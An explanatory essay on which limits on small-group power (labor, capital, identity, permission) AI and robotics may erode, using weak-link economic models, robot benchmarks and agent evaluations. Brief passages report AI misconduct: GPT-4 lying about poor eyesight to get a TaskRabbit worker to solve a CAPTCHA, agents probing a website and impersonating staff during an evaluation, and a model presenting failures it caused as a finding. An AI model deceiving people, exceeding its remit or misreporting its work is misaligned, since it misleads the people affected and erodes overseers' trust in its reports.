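# Which Limits on Small-Group Power Will Outlast Advances in AI

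## What a bottleneck is and what would make it last

A small group is a few people, or at most a few dozen, acting together without a large organization's staff, assets or official standing. Large-organization power is the ability to get results that have so far needed hundreds of people or more, such as running a major business or defeating a rival institution. Small groups have seldom had that power, partly because they don't have enough hours for all the mental work it takes, such as writing software, reading contracts, planning deliveries and answering complaints. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of this work at prices small groups can afford.

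A group with excellent AI may still lack things that a large organization has, such as warehouse workers, capital, a name that a bank will accept, a record that customers trust, or a licence. Each is a bottleneck, meaning something the group still needs and cannot get by adding more AI thinking. A bottleneck is durable if it would still limit the group after AI and robots improve greatly, and transitional if it would not. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has compared the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a blog post that quotes the comparison, puts more weight on human imperfections and on institutional and legal constraints.

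Bottlenecks limit the power to build and run things more than the power to disrupt them. Running a hospital or a payment network requires all the necessary parts at once, day after day, while disrupting somebody else's requires only that one part fail. People who can shut down a hospital's computers may have no prospect of ever running a hospital, so evidence about a group's power to disrupt is poor evidence about its power to build.

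### Technical limits, gates and rivalry limits

Some bottlenecks, such as loading a van, are technical limits that last only until engineering lets machines do the task cheaply and reliably. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) formalizes the distinction between temporary and permanent bottlenecks, building on work by the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task done or the value of one more unit of it. Whether the bottleneck lasts depends on how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work on the task. If that amount is finite, a growing supply of computing eventually meets it and the limit is transitional, but if it is infinite, people keep the task for good.

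In a numerical example, Bara assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as thinking work, and that the supply of computing grows about 22 percent a year. Under these assumptions, machines take over thinking work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Bara calls these inputs rough estimates, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing grew 50 percent a year instead, machines would take over physical work after about 45 years.

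Another sort of bottleneck is a gate, which an institution keeps in place through its ability to refuse, check or exclude people, as when a bank will not open an account. The institution can change its rules in response to what people try. Better robots don't remove a gate. It disappears when the institution drops it, when a group gets round it and the institution fails to react, or when somebody else supplies the same thing on easier terms. Unlike a robot's ability to load vans, which lasts once learned, a way round a gate can stop working. A trick that fools an identity check in March may fail in April, and the gate is then back in place.

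Economic models of AI are of little help in understanding gates. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, includes several technical bottlenecks but lists rules that would restrict the automation of occupations such as lawyer or judge only as possible additions.

Other results depend on beating rivals. If every firm in a market gets the same AI, each can do more than before, which is an absolute advantage, but may not gain a relative advantage, which is the ability to do more than its rivals. A group can overcome this rivalry limit only if it has a lead that rivals cannot copy or competes where strong rivals have not entered.

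One task can involve more than one kind of bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any human task), argues that the cost of human verification limits growth, not the cost of automation. Checking a machine's work is a technical limit to the extent that better tools could do it, and a gate to the extent that a court or an insurer requires a person to answer for the result.

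### The weak-link model

A weak link is a necessary input whose scarcity limits the whole result, however plentiful the other inputs are. Economists trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the example of a car, some of whose parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour but whose speed depends on the parts that could not. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they must still decide which matrix the computer should invert.

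The usual formula is

Y = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

where Y is the result, each x is the amount of one input, and each a is a weight for that input's importance. The number r fixes how well one input can stand in for another. At r = 1 the formula is plain addition, and a surplus of anything makes up for a shortage of anything else. Below zero, substitution is hard: if any single input falls to nothing, so does Y. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is below 1 whenever r is below zero.

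The case r = −1 (σ = ½) is easy to follow by hand. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + … + aₙ/xₙ)

Each term in the denominator lowers Y, and the scarcer the input, the larger its term. An input's share, s, is its term divided by the whole denominator. In a competitive market, this equals the fraction of total cost that goes to the input. If one input becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero, the denominator falls to (1 − s) of its old size, and Y grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). For example, an unlimited supply of an input with a 2 percent share raises Y by about 2 percent.

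Suppose a small group's power, Y, depends on five inputs: thinking, labor, money, accepted identity and permission. Each input starts at 1 and has a weight of one fifth, so Y also starts at 1. Unlimited thinking removes a fifth of the drag, which multiplies Y by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Most of that gain comes early, since ten times as much thinking already gives 1.22. The table extends the example and adds a second column for σ = 0.3, where substitution is even harder.

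| Inputs in unlimited supply | Power at σ = 0.5 (r = −1) | Power at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Thinking | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Thinking and labor | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Thinking, labor and money | 2.5 | 1.48 |
| All except permission | 5 | 1.99 |
| All five | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At r = −1, making four of the five inputs unlimited multiplies power by five, but power stays capped until the fifth is unlimited too. Each limit removed raises power by a larger percentage than the last, with successive gains of 25, 33, 50 and 100 percent.

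By this arithmetic, whoever controls the last limited input has a great deal of leverage. At the start, an institution that cuts the group's permission by 10 percent reduces the group's power by about 2 percent. When the other four inputs are unlimited, the same cut reduces it by 10 percent.

The equal shares are invented, since permission has no market price to consult. The value of r is a more serious doubt, because some of these inputs can replace one another more easily than the example allows. Money hires labor, for instance, and a good reputation attracts money. If the inputs were substitutable enough (σ of 1 or more), a single unlimited input would remove the ceiling. Accepted identity and permission seem hardest to replace, because a bank or a regulator can refuse the substitute.

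### What past automation suggests

There is some evidence on σ for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, the mean in a review of many studies of how easily machines and labor replace each other; other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They also report that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. When an input becomes abundant and its share of income shrinks, a larger share goes to the scarce inputs used with it.

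Jones and Tonetti's model treats production as a fixed set of essential tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. To learn which tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

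On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth (growth in output beyond what extra labor and equipment explain). Similarly, a small group may gain less from improving its AI at work the AI already does than from starting to use AI for work that its current AI cannot do at all.

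The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is double the true pace, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The same formula shows that automating only some tasks brings a limited gain, even if machines can do those tasks without limit. Unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent. If machines could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a near-identical figure from Jones's essay, 19 percent, with cognitive labor at half of all inputs. At σ = 0.3, unlimited automation of 95 percent of tasks would multiply output only about 3.6 times. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people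 get better at the remaining 5 percent.

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

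Jones and Tonetti assume for simplicity that once machines take over a task, people never take it back. This is reasonable for tilling soil or welding car bodies, but institutions can reverse automation. For example, a regulator can require a human signature on a form that software used to file alone. The model therefore describes how technical limits fall, but not how gatekeepers respond to automation.

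### Are the scenarios too slow?

The blogger Bayesian Investor, writing in July 2026, expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, because robots able to do general labor should arrive around then. The blogger argues that once human labor is no longer the weak link, σ stops mattering for this question, and something like energy slows growth instead.

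In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, even though inventors have every incentive to target the bottlenecks. Coey adds that the model leaves out AI as a digital worker whose numbers grow with investment, and that four decades of data reveal little about what changed in the last three to five years. Coey grants that proposing such extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

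Jones and Tonetti base their projected pace on measured automation because they regard AI as the latest stage of a process at least a century old. For the fast case, they chose a sector where automation has been rapid. They present the two cases as extremes, with the truth probably between them. In his May 2026 slides, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also raises the fast case to 13 percent growth by 2040.

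The critics are right about the data. The series for private business ends in 2023 and those for computers and software end in 2017, before most of the progress in dispute. No growth model can settle whether general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030, because that is a forecast about engineering. If the critics are right about that too, technical limits will fall sooner than Jones and Tonetti think, but somebody would still have to license a kindergarten run by a robot.

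### Harm needs only one broken link

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up its risks. Large gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the necessary tasks, but damaging one link can cause great harm immediately. Jones gives the example of a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

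In the five-input example, an unlimited supply of one input raises the result by 25 percent, but losing nine tenths of that input lowers it by 64 percent.

Amodei divides the dangers similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He fears that AI will let individuals and small groups cause destruction on a scale once possible only for people with rare training, who also tended to have stable lives and much to lose. He expects seizures of power to come more from larger, more established actors. He thinks the best objection to the first fear is that few people who want to do mass harm have the patience for a project of many months, even with an AI to guide them, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

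Attempts at disruption also face gates. Anthropic filters out requests for help with biological weapons, and on some of its models the filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Other gates let dangerous requests through. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a test order containing a dangerous pathogen's sequence. No federal rule required them to screen the order.

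### Two forecasts

One forecast is that AI will erode each bottleneck in turn. Robots would supply labor, automated trading would supply money, and manufactured identities and reputations would supply trust. Autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) would do business before anyone had decided whether to allow it. The rising gains in the table make this forecast persuasive, because each input a group secures makes the next one more worth pursuing. A similar hope, that computers would free people from the state, is decades old.

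The rival forecast is that gatekeepers will restore the bottleneck. Banks, platforms and governments would notice the losses and tighten the checks that still work. This forecast relies on the leverage held by whoever controls the last scarce input, because the more a group has of everything else, the more it loses when that input is refused. Small groups would make real gains for a while and then lose them, and more and more of the remaining bottlenecks would be ones that somebody has chosen to keep.

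## Whether robots will replace the workers that projects need

A small group with excellent AI still needs people to pack boxes, lay cables and clean floors. If robots learn to do such work cheaply and reliably, the need for workers will be only a temporary limit on what small groups can do. Robots improved quickly in 2026, but the winner of that year's main contest in simulated household chores failed more than half of its attempts.

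### How a robot model works

An ordinary factory robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed. A general-purpose robot model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and puts out motor commands. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle. The model receives images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, along with the positions of its joints. It starts from random numbers and refines them in four passes into a plan of 32 small movements, which cover about two seconds. Each movement sets 23 values for the wheeled base, torso, arms and grippers. The robot carries out part of the plan, then takes new images and makes a new plan.

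Most training uses demonstrations, in which human operators steer a robot through a task by remote control. Training adjusts the model until its commands resemble the operators'. He and colleagues used 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each of 100 tasks. Developers can add practice, in which the robot tries a task and training reinforces what worked. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence also trains on clumsy attempts, labeling each with its speed and quality so that the model can learn from bad runs and still produce good ones on request.

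Some researchers skip robot training and have a general language model choose where the gripper should go next, while conventional software calculates the joint angles.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it on a low shelf. A smaller version of the model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

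Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with five-fingered hands, and it can pack objects tightly with two-fingered grippers. Parada gives no success rates for either, so these examples don't show how far hands lag behind grippers. Hands are certainly harder to control, because a gripper needs only one command, to open or close, while the hand that Google used has 22 independent movements, almost as many as the whole robot in He and colleagues' system. The benchmarks below all use grippers, so they are weak evidence about work that needs fingers.

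π0.7, released in April 2026, can transfer skills between robots. It folded laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who were trying those arms for the first time, and who had an average of 375 hours' experience of remote control. When Physical Intelligence asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task absent from its training, it made a few false starts and left the job unfinished. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Coaching of this kind would suit a small group, which can't afford thousands of demonstrations.

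The best commercial evidence concerns an earlier model, π0.6. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two firms that use it. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reported a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model failed. Weave, which folds clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, reported that it halved human interventions per load by adding its own data to the model's early training. Both firms sell robots and chose which results to show.

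Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* is a more systematic test. It sets 100 full-length chores in seven simulated scenes, and the robot must move between rooms, handle many objects and use appliances. An attempt counts as a full success only if the robot meets every goal within one and a half times the average human time. In the official private test, with 20 versions of each chore, the winner fully succeeded in 48.2 percent of attempts, and He and colleagues came second with 41.2 percent. The 2025 winner managed 12.4 percent, with 50 chores and a looser time limit. He and colleagues' system scored 38.1 percent in their own tests on those original 50 chores, so the improvement isn't explained by the new chores being easier.

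He and colleagues also used a more generous measure, counting the best result that any version of their system had achieved on each test case, and success rose to 79.5 percent. The robot could therefore do most of the chores, but not consistently.

Handling objects remains the hardest part for robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) compares the causes of failure on ten chores in 2025, when the team won, and 2026, when it came ninth. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order roughly halved, from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes, and falls also became rarer. Failures of dexterity rose slightly, from 29.8 to 32.2, partly because robots that avoid early mistakes reach more of the difficult grasps.

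*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test of physical robots, which a non-profit runs without commercial funding. Ten robot models attempted 18 tasks with real arms, including inserting a charger and hanging mugs. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 percent of 180 trials. Expert humans steering the same kinds of arms by remote control succeeded every time, which suggests that the models failed because of poor control rather than inadequate hardware. These results date from July 2026 and don't include π0.7.

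Results on RoboDojo's simulated tasks show how fast the field is moving. In early July the best model succeeded 8.8 percent of the time, against 76 percent for human experts. By September 10 the best specialized model had reached 19.3 percent. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI with no special robot training, reached 22.5 percent. Astra's results varied widely from task to task. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60 percent of trials, while no specialized model exceeded 1 percent, but it never inserted test tubes into a rack, which the best specialized model did 59 percent of the time.

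In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general models control real robot arms. The best scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The leading models averaged 45 to 48 percent, but this includes credit for partial progress, and they seldom finished a whole task within the limit of 40 actions. The trend covers only four months, and because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, they can double only once more.

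Robots still perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robot maker X Square Robot, the best of four models succeeded 53.9 percent of the time in familiar simulated conditions and 34.3 percent in new ones. A small group that rents a cluttered workshop should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

### Why reliability matters so much

Even a small error rate at each step makes a long job likely to fail. If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing without a mistake is pⁿ.

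| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent is enough for it to usually finish a 100-step job that it would otherwise usually fail.

The BEHAVIOR results give a rough estimate of how reliably robots can do chores. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 chores into 413 stages, or about four each. If the stages were equally hard, the winner's 48.2 percent would imply success of about 83 percent per stage. At the winner's overall rate, a robot would complete ten such chores in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

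This calculation assumes that one mistake ends the job, which is too pessimistic when a robot can notice a mistake and try again. If a robot recovers from a share r of its failures, its chance of completing each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports measurements of r on a real coffee-making robot. After a failure at one step of handling the filter, the robot recovered 14 percent of the time by retrying alone, and 94 percent of the time with an added module that used the history of the failed attempt. For a job of 100 steps at 99 percent each, the same change in r would raise the chance of finishing from about 42 to 94 percent.

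Robots can't recover from every mistake, though. When the stronger models in Leet and colleagues' trials scored badly, it was usually because they had made an error that nobody could undo from the robot's position, such as knocking an object off the table or shooting a pen cap out of reach. Spilling a chemical or cutting a cable would be worse.

Proving that a robot is highly reliable also takes many trials. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that published tests usually include fewer than 15 trials per task. A robot that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of only 75 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing 99.9 percent takes about 3,000. A large warehouse company gets that many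 from its normal operations, but a group with two robots would have to spend weeks testing or trust the seller.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Humanoid robots are no longer expensive by the standards of industrial equipment. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X offered its home humanoid, NEO, for $20,000. Over three years of 2,000 working hours each, that price comes to $3.33 an hour. American hand laborers and material movers earned a median of about $18 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

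Comparing those two numbers is misleading, because the robot may be slow and may need help. A fairer figure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

C = (h + a·w) / v

Here h is the machine's hourly cost, a is the share of the time it needs a human helper, w is the helper's hourly wage, and v is the robot's speed relative to a person. Suppose the robot works at half human speed and the helper earns $18 an hour. If the robot needs help 3.6 percent of the time, which is one way to read Ultra's figure, the work a person does in an hour costs about $8. If somebody has to watch the robot constantly, the same work costs about $43, and it would cost $36 even if the robot were free. Once machines are this cheap, the cost of the work depends more on how much human help they need than on their purchase price.

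The example leaves out the costs of repairs, electricity, installation and breakages. It also assumes that a $20,000 humanoid could do warehouse work, which its price does not prove.

General language models are a more expensive way to run a robot. Larchenko and colleagues gave Astra control of 14 chores on which their own model was weak. Astra's average score, with partial credit, was 0.64, compared with 0.11 for their model. But a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements would take in real time, and cost tens of dollars in computing. A laborer earns less than a dollar in the two or three minutes those movements would take. This gap may close soon. In Leet and colleagues' tests, the lowest computing cost per completed part of a task fell by a factor of 6.2 in four months, and the fastest models worked 4.4 times as fast.

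Sales figures overstate how much work robots do. The Chinese maker Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but shipments include robots bought for laboratories, classrooms and stage shows. The number of robots doing paid work is a stricter measure. In February 2026 Ultra had a fleet earning revenue across the United States and was working toward hundreds of deployments. Its robots fit into existing packing stations and do a narrow range of tasks, so they are closer to specialized equipment than to a worker who can do whatever job comes up.

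### How quickly robots could multiply

Robots could become abundant quickly if they built one another. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario in which AI first directs human workers so well that physical output grows perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories start to build more robots and more factories. Forethought estimates that with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, this industrial base could double about once a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become about 10 million in a decade.

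The doubling depends on robots doing every essential job, including mining, machine repair and construction, since any job left to people would hold back the rest. Factories also need land, power and permission to build. The test results don't rule out Forethought's scenario, but they suggest that its fully robotic stage has not begun. Success in the BEHAVIOR Challenge roughly quadrupled in a year, which supports the scenario. If progress continues at a similar rate, Bayesian Investor's date of about 2030 for robots that can do general labor looks more plausible than the 92 years in Bara's example.

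Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, expects much slower progress. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers are training robots on the wrong data. Human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors, and videos of people at work don't record what those sensors detect, so more video will not make robots dexterous.

Some of the 2026 results support Brooks. In one of Leet and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to pinch the thin wall of a bowl, and the gripper's reading was the same whether or not it had caught anything. Weaker models wasted moves regrasping bowls they already held. But the stronger models made up for the missing sense of touch by lifting the bowl to see whether it came up, and all five completed the task in at least 70 percent of trials. The human operators in RoboDojo completed every real task with simple robot arms, which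 also counts against Brooks. His objection is strongest for work such as surgery, wiring and fine assembly, and weaker for carrying, sorting and packing, which a two-fingered gripper can do with good enough software.

### What robots would change for a small group

A small group can hire people instead of waiting for robots. Temporary staff, contractors and delivery firms already supply physical work by the hour, and AI can write the instructions, plan the shifts and check photographs of the results. Forethought's tenfold increase from AI-directed workers would need no new robots. A lawful project with money can already get labor more easily than a licence or a bank account.

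AI agents can hire people for errands, such as collecting a parcel, through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. An agent that can place orders no longer needs a robot body for many small jobs, but it still needs someone's money and an account that the marketplace accepts.

A group with bad intentions has reason to avoid human workers, who can refuse, quit or call the police. This is a check on projects that need many workers, since each recruit is another possible witness. The check is weaker when each worker sees only a fragment of the project. In a 2023 safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, researchers had the model ask a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

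Robots would replace workers who might refuse a job on grounds of conscience, but other people would keep some control. If a robot needs remote help, even a few times per shift, the people who provide it can see some of the robot's work. Developers can also build refusals into the software. Leet and colleagues gave their models a command for abandoning unsafe tasks, and Google tests whether its robot-planning model refuses unsafe actions. Google offers the models that move its robots only to selected partners, so it can turn a customer away.

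Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, weaken this control. Physical Intelligence released the weights of π0.5 in 2025, and Larchenko and colleagues published the model behind their 2026 entry. A group that runs such a model on its own computer doesn't need the developer's continued consent. It still needs a robot, and the manufacturer may be able to disable a connected robot remotely, withhold updates or refuse to sell spare parts. This gives the manufacturer less power if many rivals sell robots that work without their maker's cooperation.

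Cheaper labor would help legitimate small groups most where wages are the main cost, as in packing, cleaning and simple assembly. In the weak-link example, adding unlimited labor to unlimited thinking raised a group's power by a third, after which the remaining inputs limited it. A team with fifty capable robots would still need to find a building, buy materials, connect enough electricity, insure the site and pass a fire inspection.

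## Whether AI agents can replace an organization's staff

Much of an organization's staff works at a computer, writing code, answering customers, collecting payments and preparing reports. AI agents can attempt all of this work, and in late 2026 the best ones did parts of it well, but they failed often enough that somebody had to check the results. Medvi, the best-known two-person company built with AI, used AI for some functions and paid licensed organizations to perform others.

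### What agents do and what people still do

An agent asked why refunds rose in May might work for minutes or hours, opening files, running programs and trying again when something fails. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes this as a shift from single exchanges with a chatbot to long delegated tasks. Agents can also save people from consulting one another. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that agents have replaced some troubleshooting sessions among OpenAI's staff.

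In a small online business, agents can maintain the website, write advertisements, answer routine complaints and track which products sell. People still approve risky actions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which the company's AI, Claude, found and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

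People also sign contracts, tax returns and bank applications, because an agent has no legal standing. The person or company behind an agent has to answer for any damage it does. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three incidents from October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The agents reached no private data, but a two-person firm whose agent did this to a customer would have to account for it.

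### How well agents do real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the work against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

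Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the standard of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

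A score of 82 percent does not mean that a firm can do without 82 percent of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every October submission. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying so little text that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

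In the November test, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one agent to check another.

Even so, agents can take over an organization's work one task at a time. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

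Results vary widely with the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio, and counts a success only when human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent at the index's release to 15.8 percent, achieved by Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* show a top score of 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. Mercor designed the test and sells its services to AI developers, which may have affected the result, but the work also differs. Current models handle spreadsheets and contracts better than video.

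Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That standard leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, and he notes that most jobs involve more than using a computer. His assessment is compatible with Epoch's results, since an agent can excel at many tasks and still be unable to hold a job.

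### How much checking limits the gain

The best figures on long tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates that its own agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

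As The Rundown AI notes, the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, which a small group would also have to learn.

A simple calculation shows how success rates translate into staff. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes a fraction k of the time a person would need to do the task. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. The person then gets through

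M = 1 / (k + 1 − p)

times as much work as before. If a three-hour task takes half an hour to check, k is about 17 percent.

| Agent's success rate | Checking time, as a share of doing the task | Work per person |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 17% | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 10% | 3.3 times |
| 95% | 5% | 10 times |
| 99% | 1% | 50 times |

For one person to do the work of fifty using AI agents, the agents must almost never fail, and the person must be able to check three hours of work in under two minutes. Better agents can't make this possible if checking stays slow.

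The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the checker catches every mistake. The first assumption is too harsh, because a hint may be enough to rescue the attempt. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The second is too generous. In October 2026 OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

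A survey of 101 OpenAI staff implies a gain in the same low range. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much. This figure is based on opinions about unusually difficult work, and a firm that mostly answers routine emails could gain far more.

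Heavy use of agents is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A five-person group working the same way would pay $3 million a year. Most small businesses need much less, but a group trying to match a large research staff could be limited by its budget instead of by how much thinking its members can do.

### An AI shopkeeper

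Running a business also requires judgment about whom to trust and when to say no. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs studied this in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers by chat, while Andon Labs staff moved the goods. The shop lost money in the first trial, in spring 2025. Claude sold items below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them.

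For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper tools for tracking costs and customers, and added another AI as its chief executive. By December 2025, weeks with losses had become rare, and the business had opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The AI chief executive was less useful because it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

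The agents' worst mistakes were about rules and authority. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. These models were about a year older than the ones Epoch tested in November 2026, and many customers were trying to trick them for fun, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But the shop improved partly because people wrote its procedures, and people stopped it from breaking the law.

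### What the growth of solo companies shows

If agents are replacing staff, more people should be starting companies alone, and data from the payments company Stripe suggest that they are. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that founders without partners accounted for 63 percent of new C corporations set up through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, in the second quarter of 2026. C corporations are the standard American form for companies that want outside investors. The number of solo operators earning more than $100,000 a year has risen by a third since 2022.

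Stripe sells incorporation and payment services to these founders, and the article ends by inviting them to sign up. The article's figures cover only Stripe's customers, so they can't show how common solo founding is elsewhere. A solo founder may also have employees, because Stripe's definition only excludes companies with co-founders.

The gains are concentrated among the most successful founders. In 2025 the top tenth of solo founders earned 61 times as much in their first six months as the median solo founder, up from 34 times four years earlier. The median founder's revenue fell that year. The successful founders sold to an average of 10 countries in their first month, compared with three for the median. Startups whose products depended on AI models earned almost twice as much after two years as other solo startups. This doesn't prove that AI let one person do more, since customers may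 have wanted AI products.

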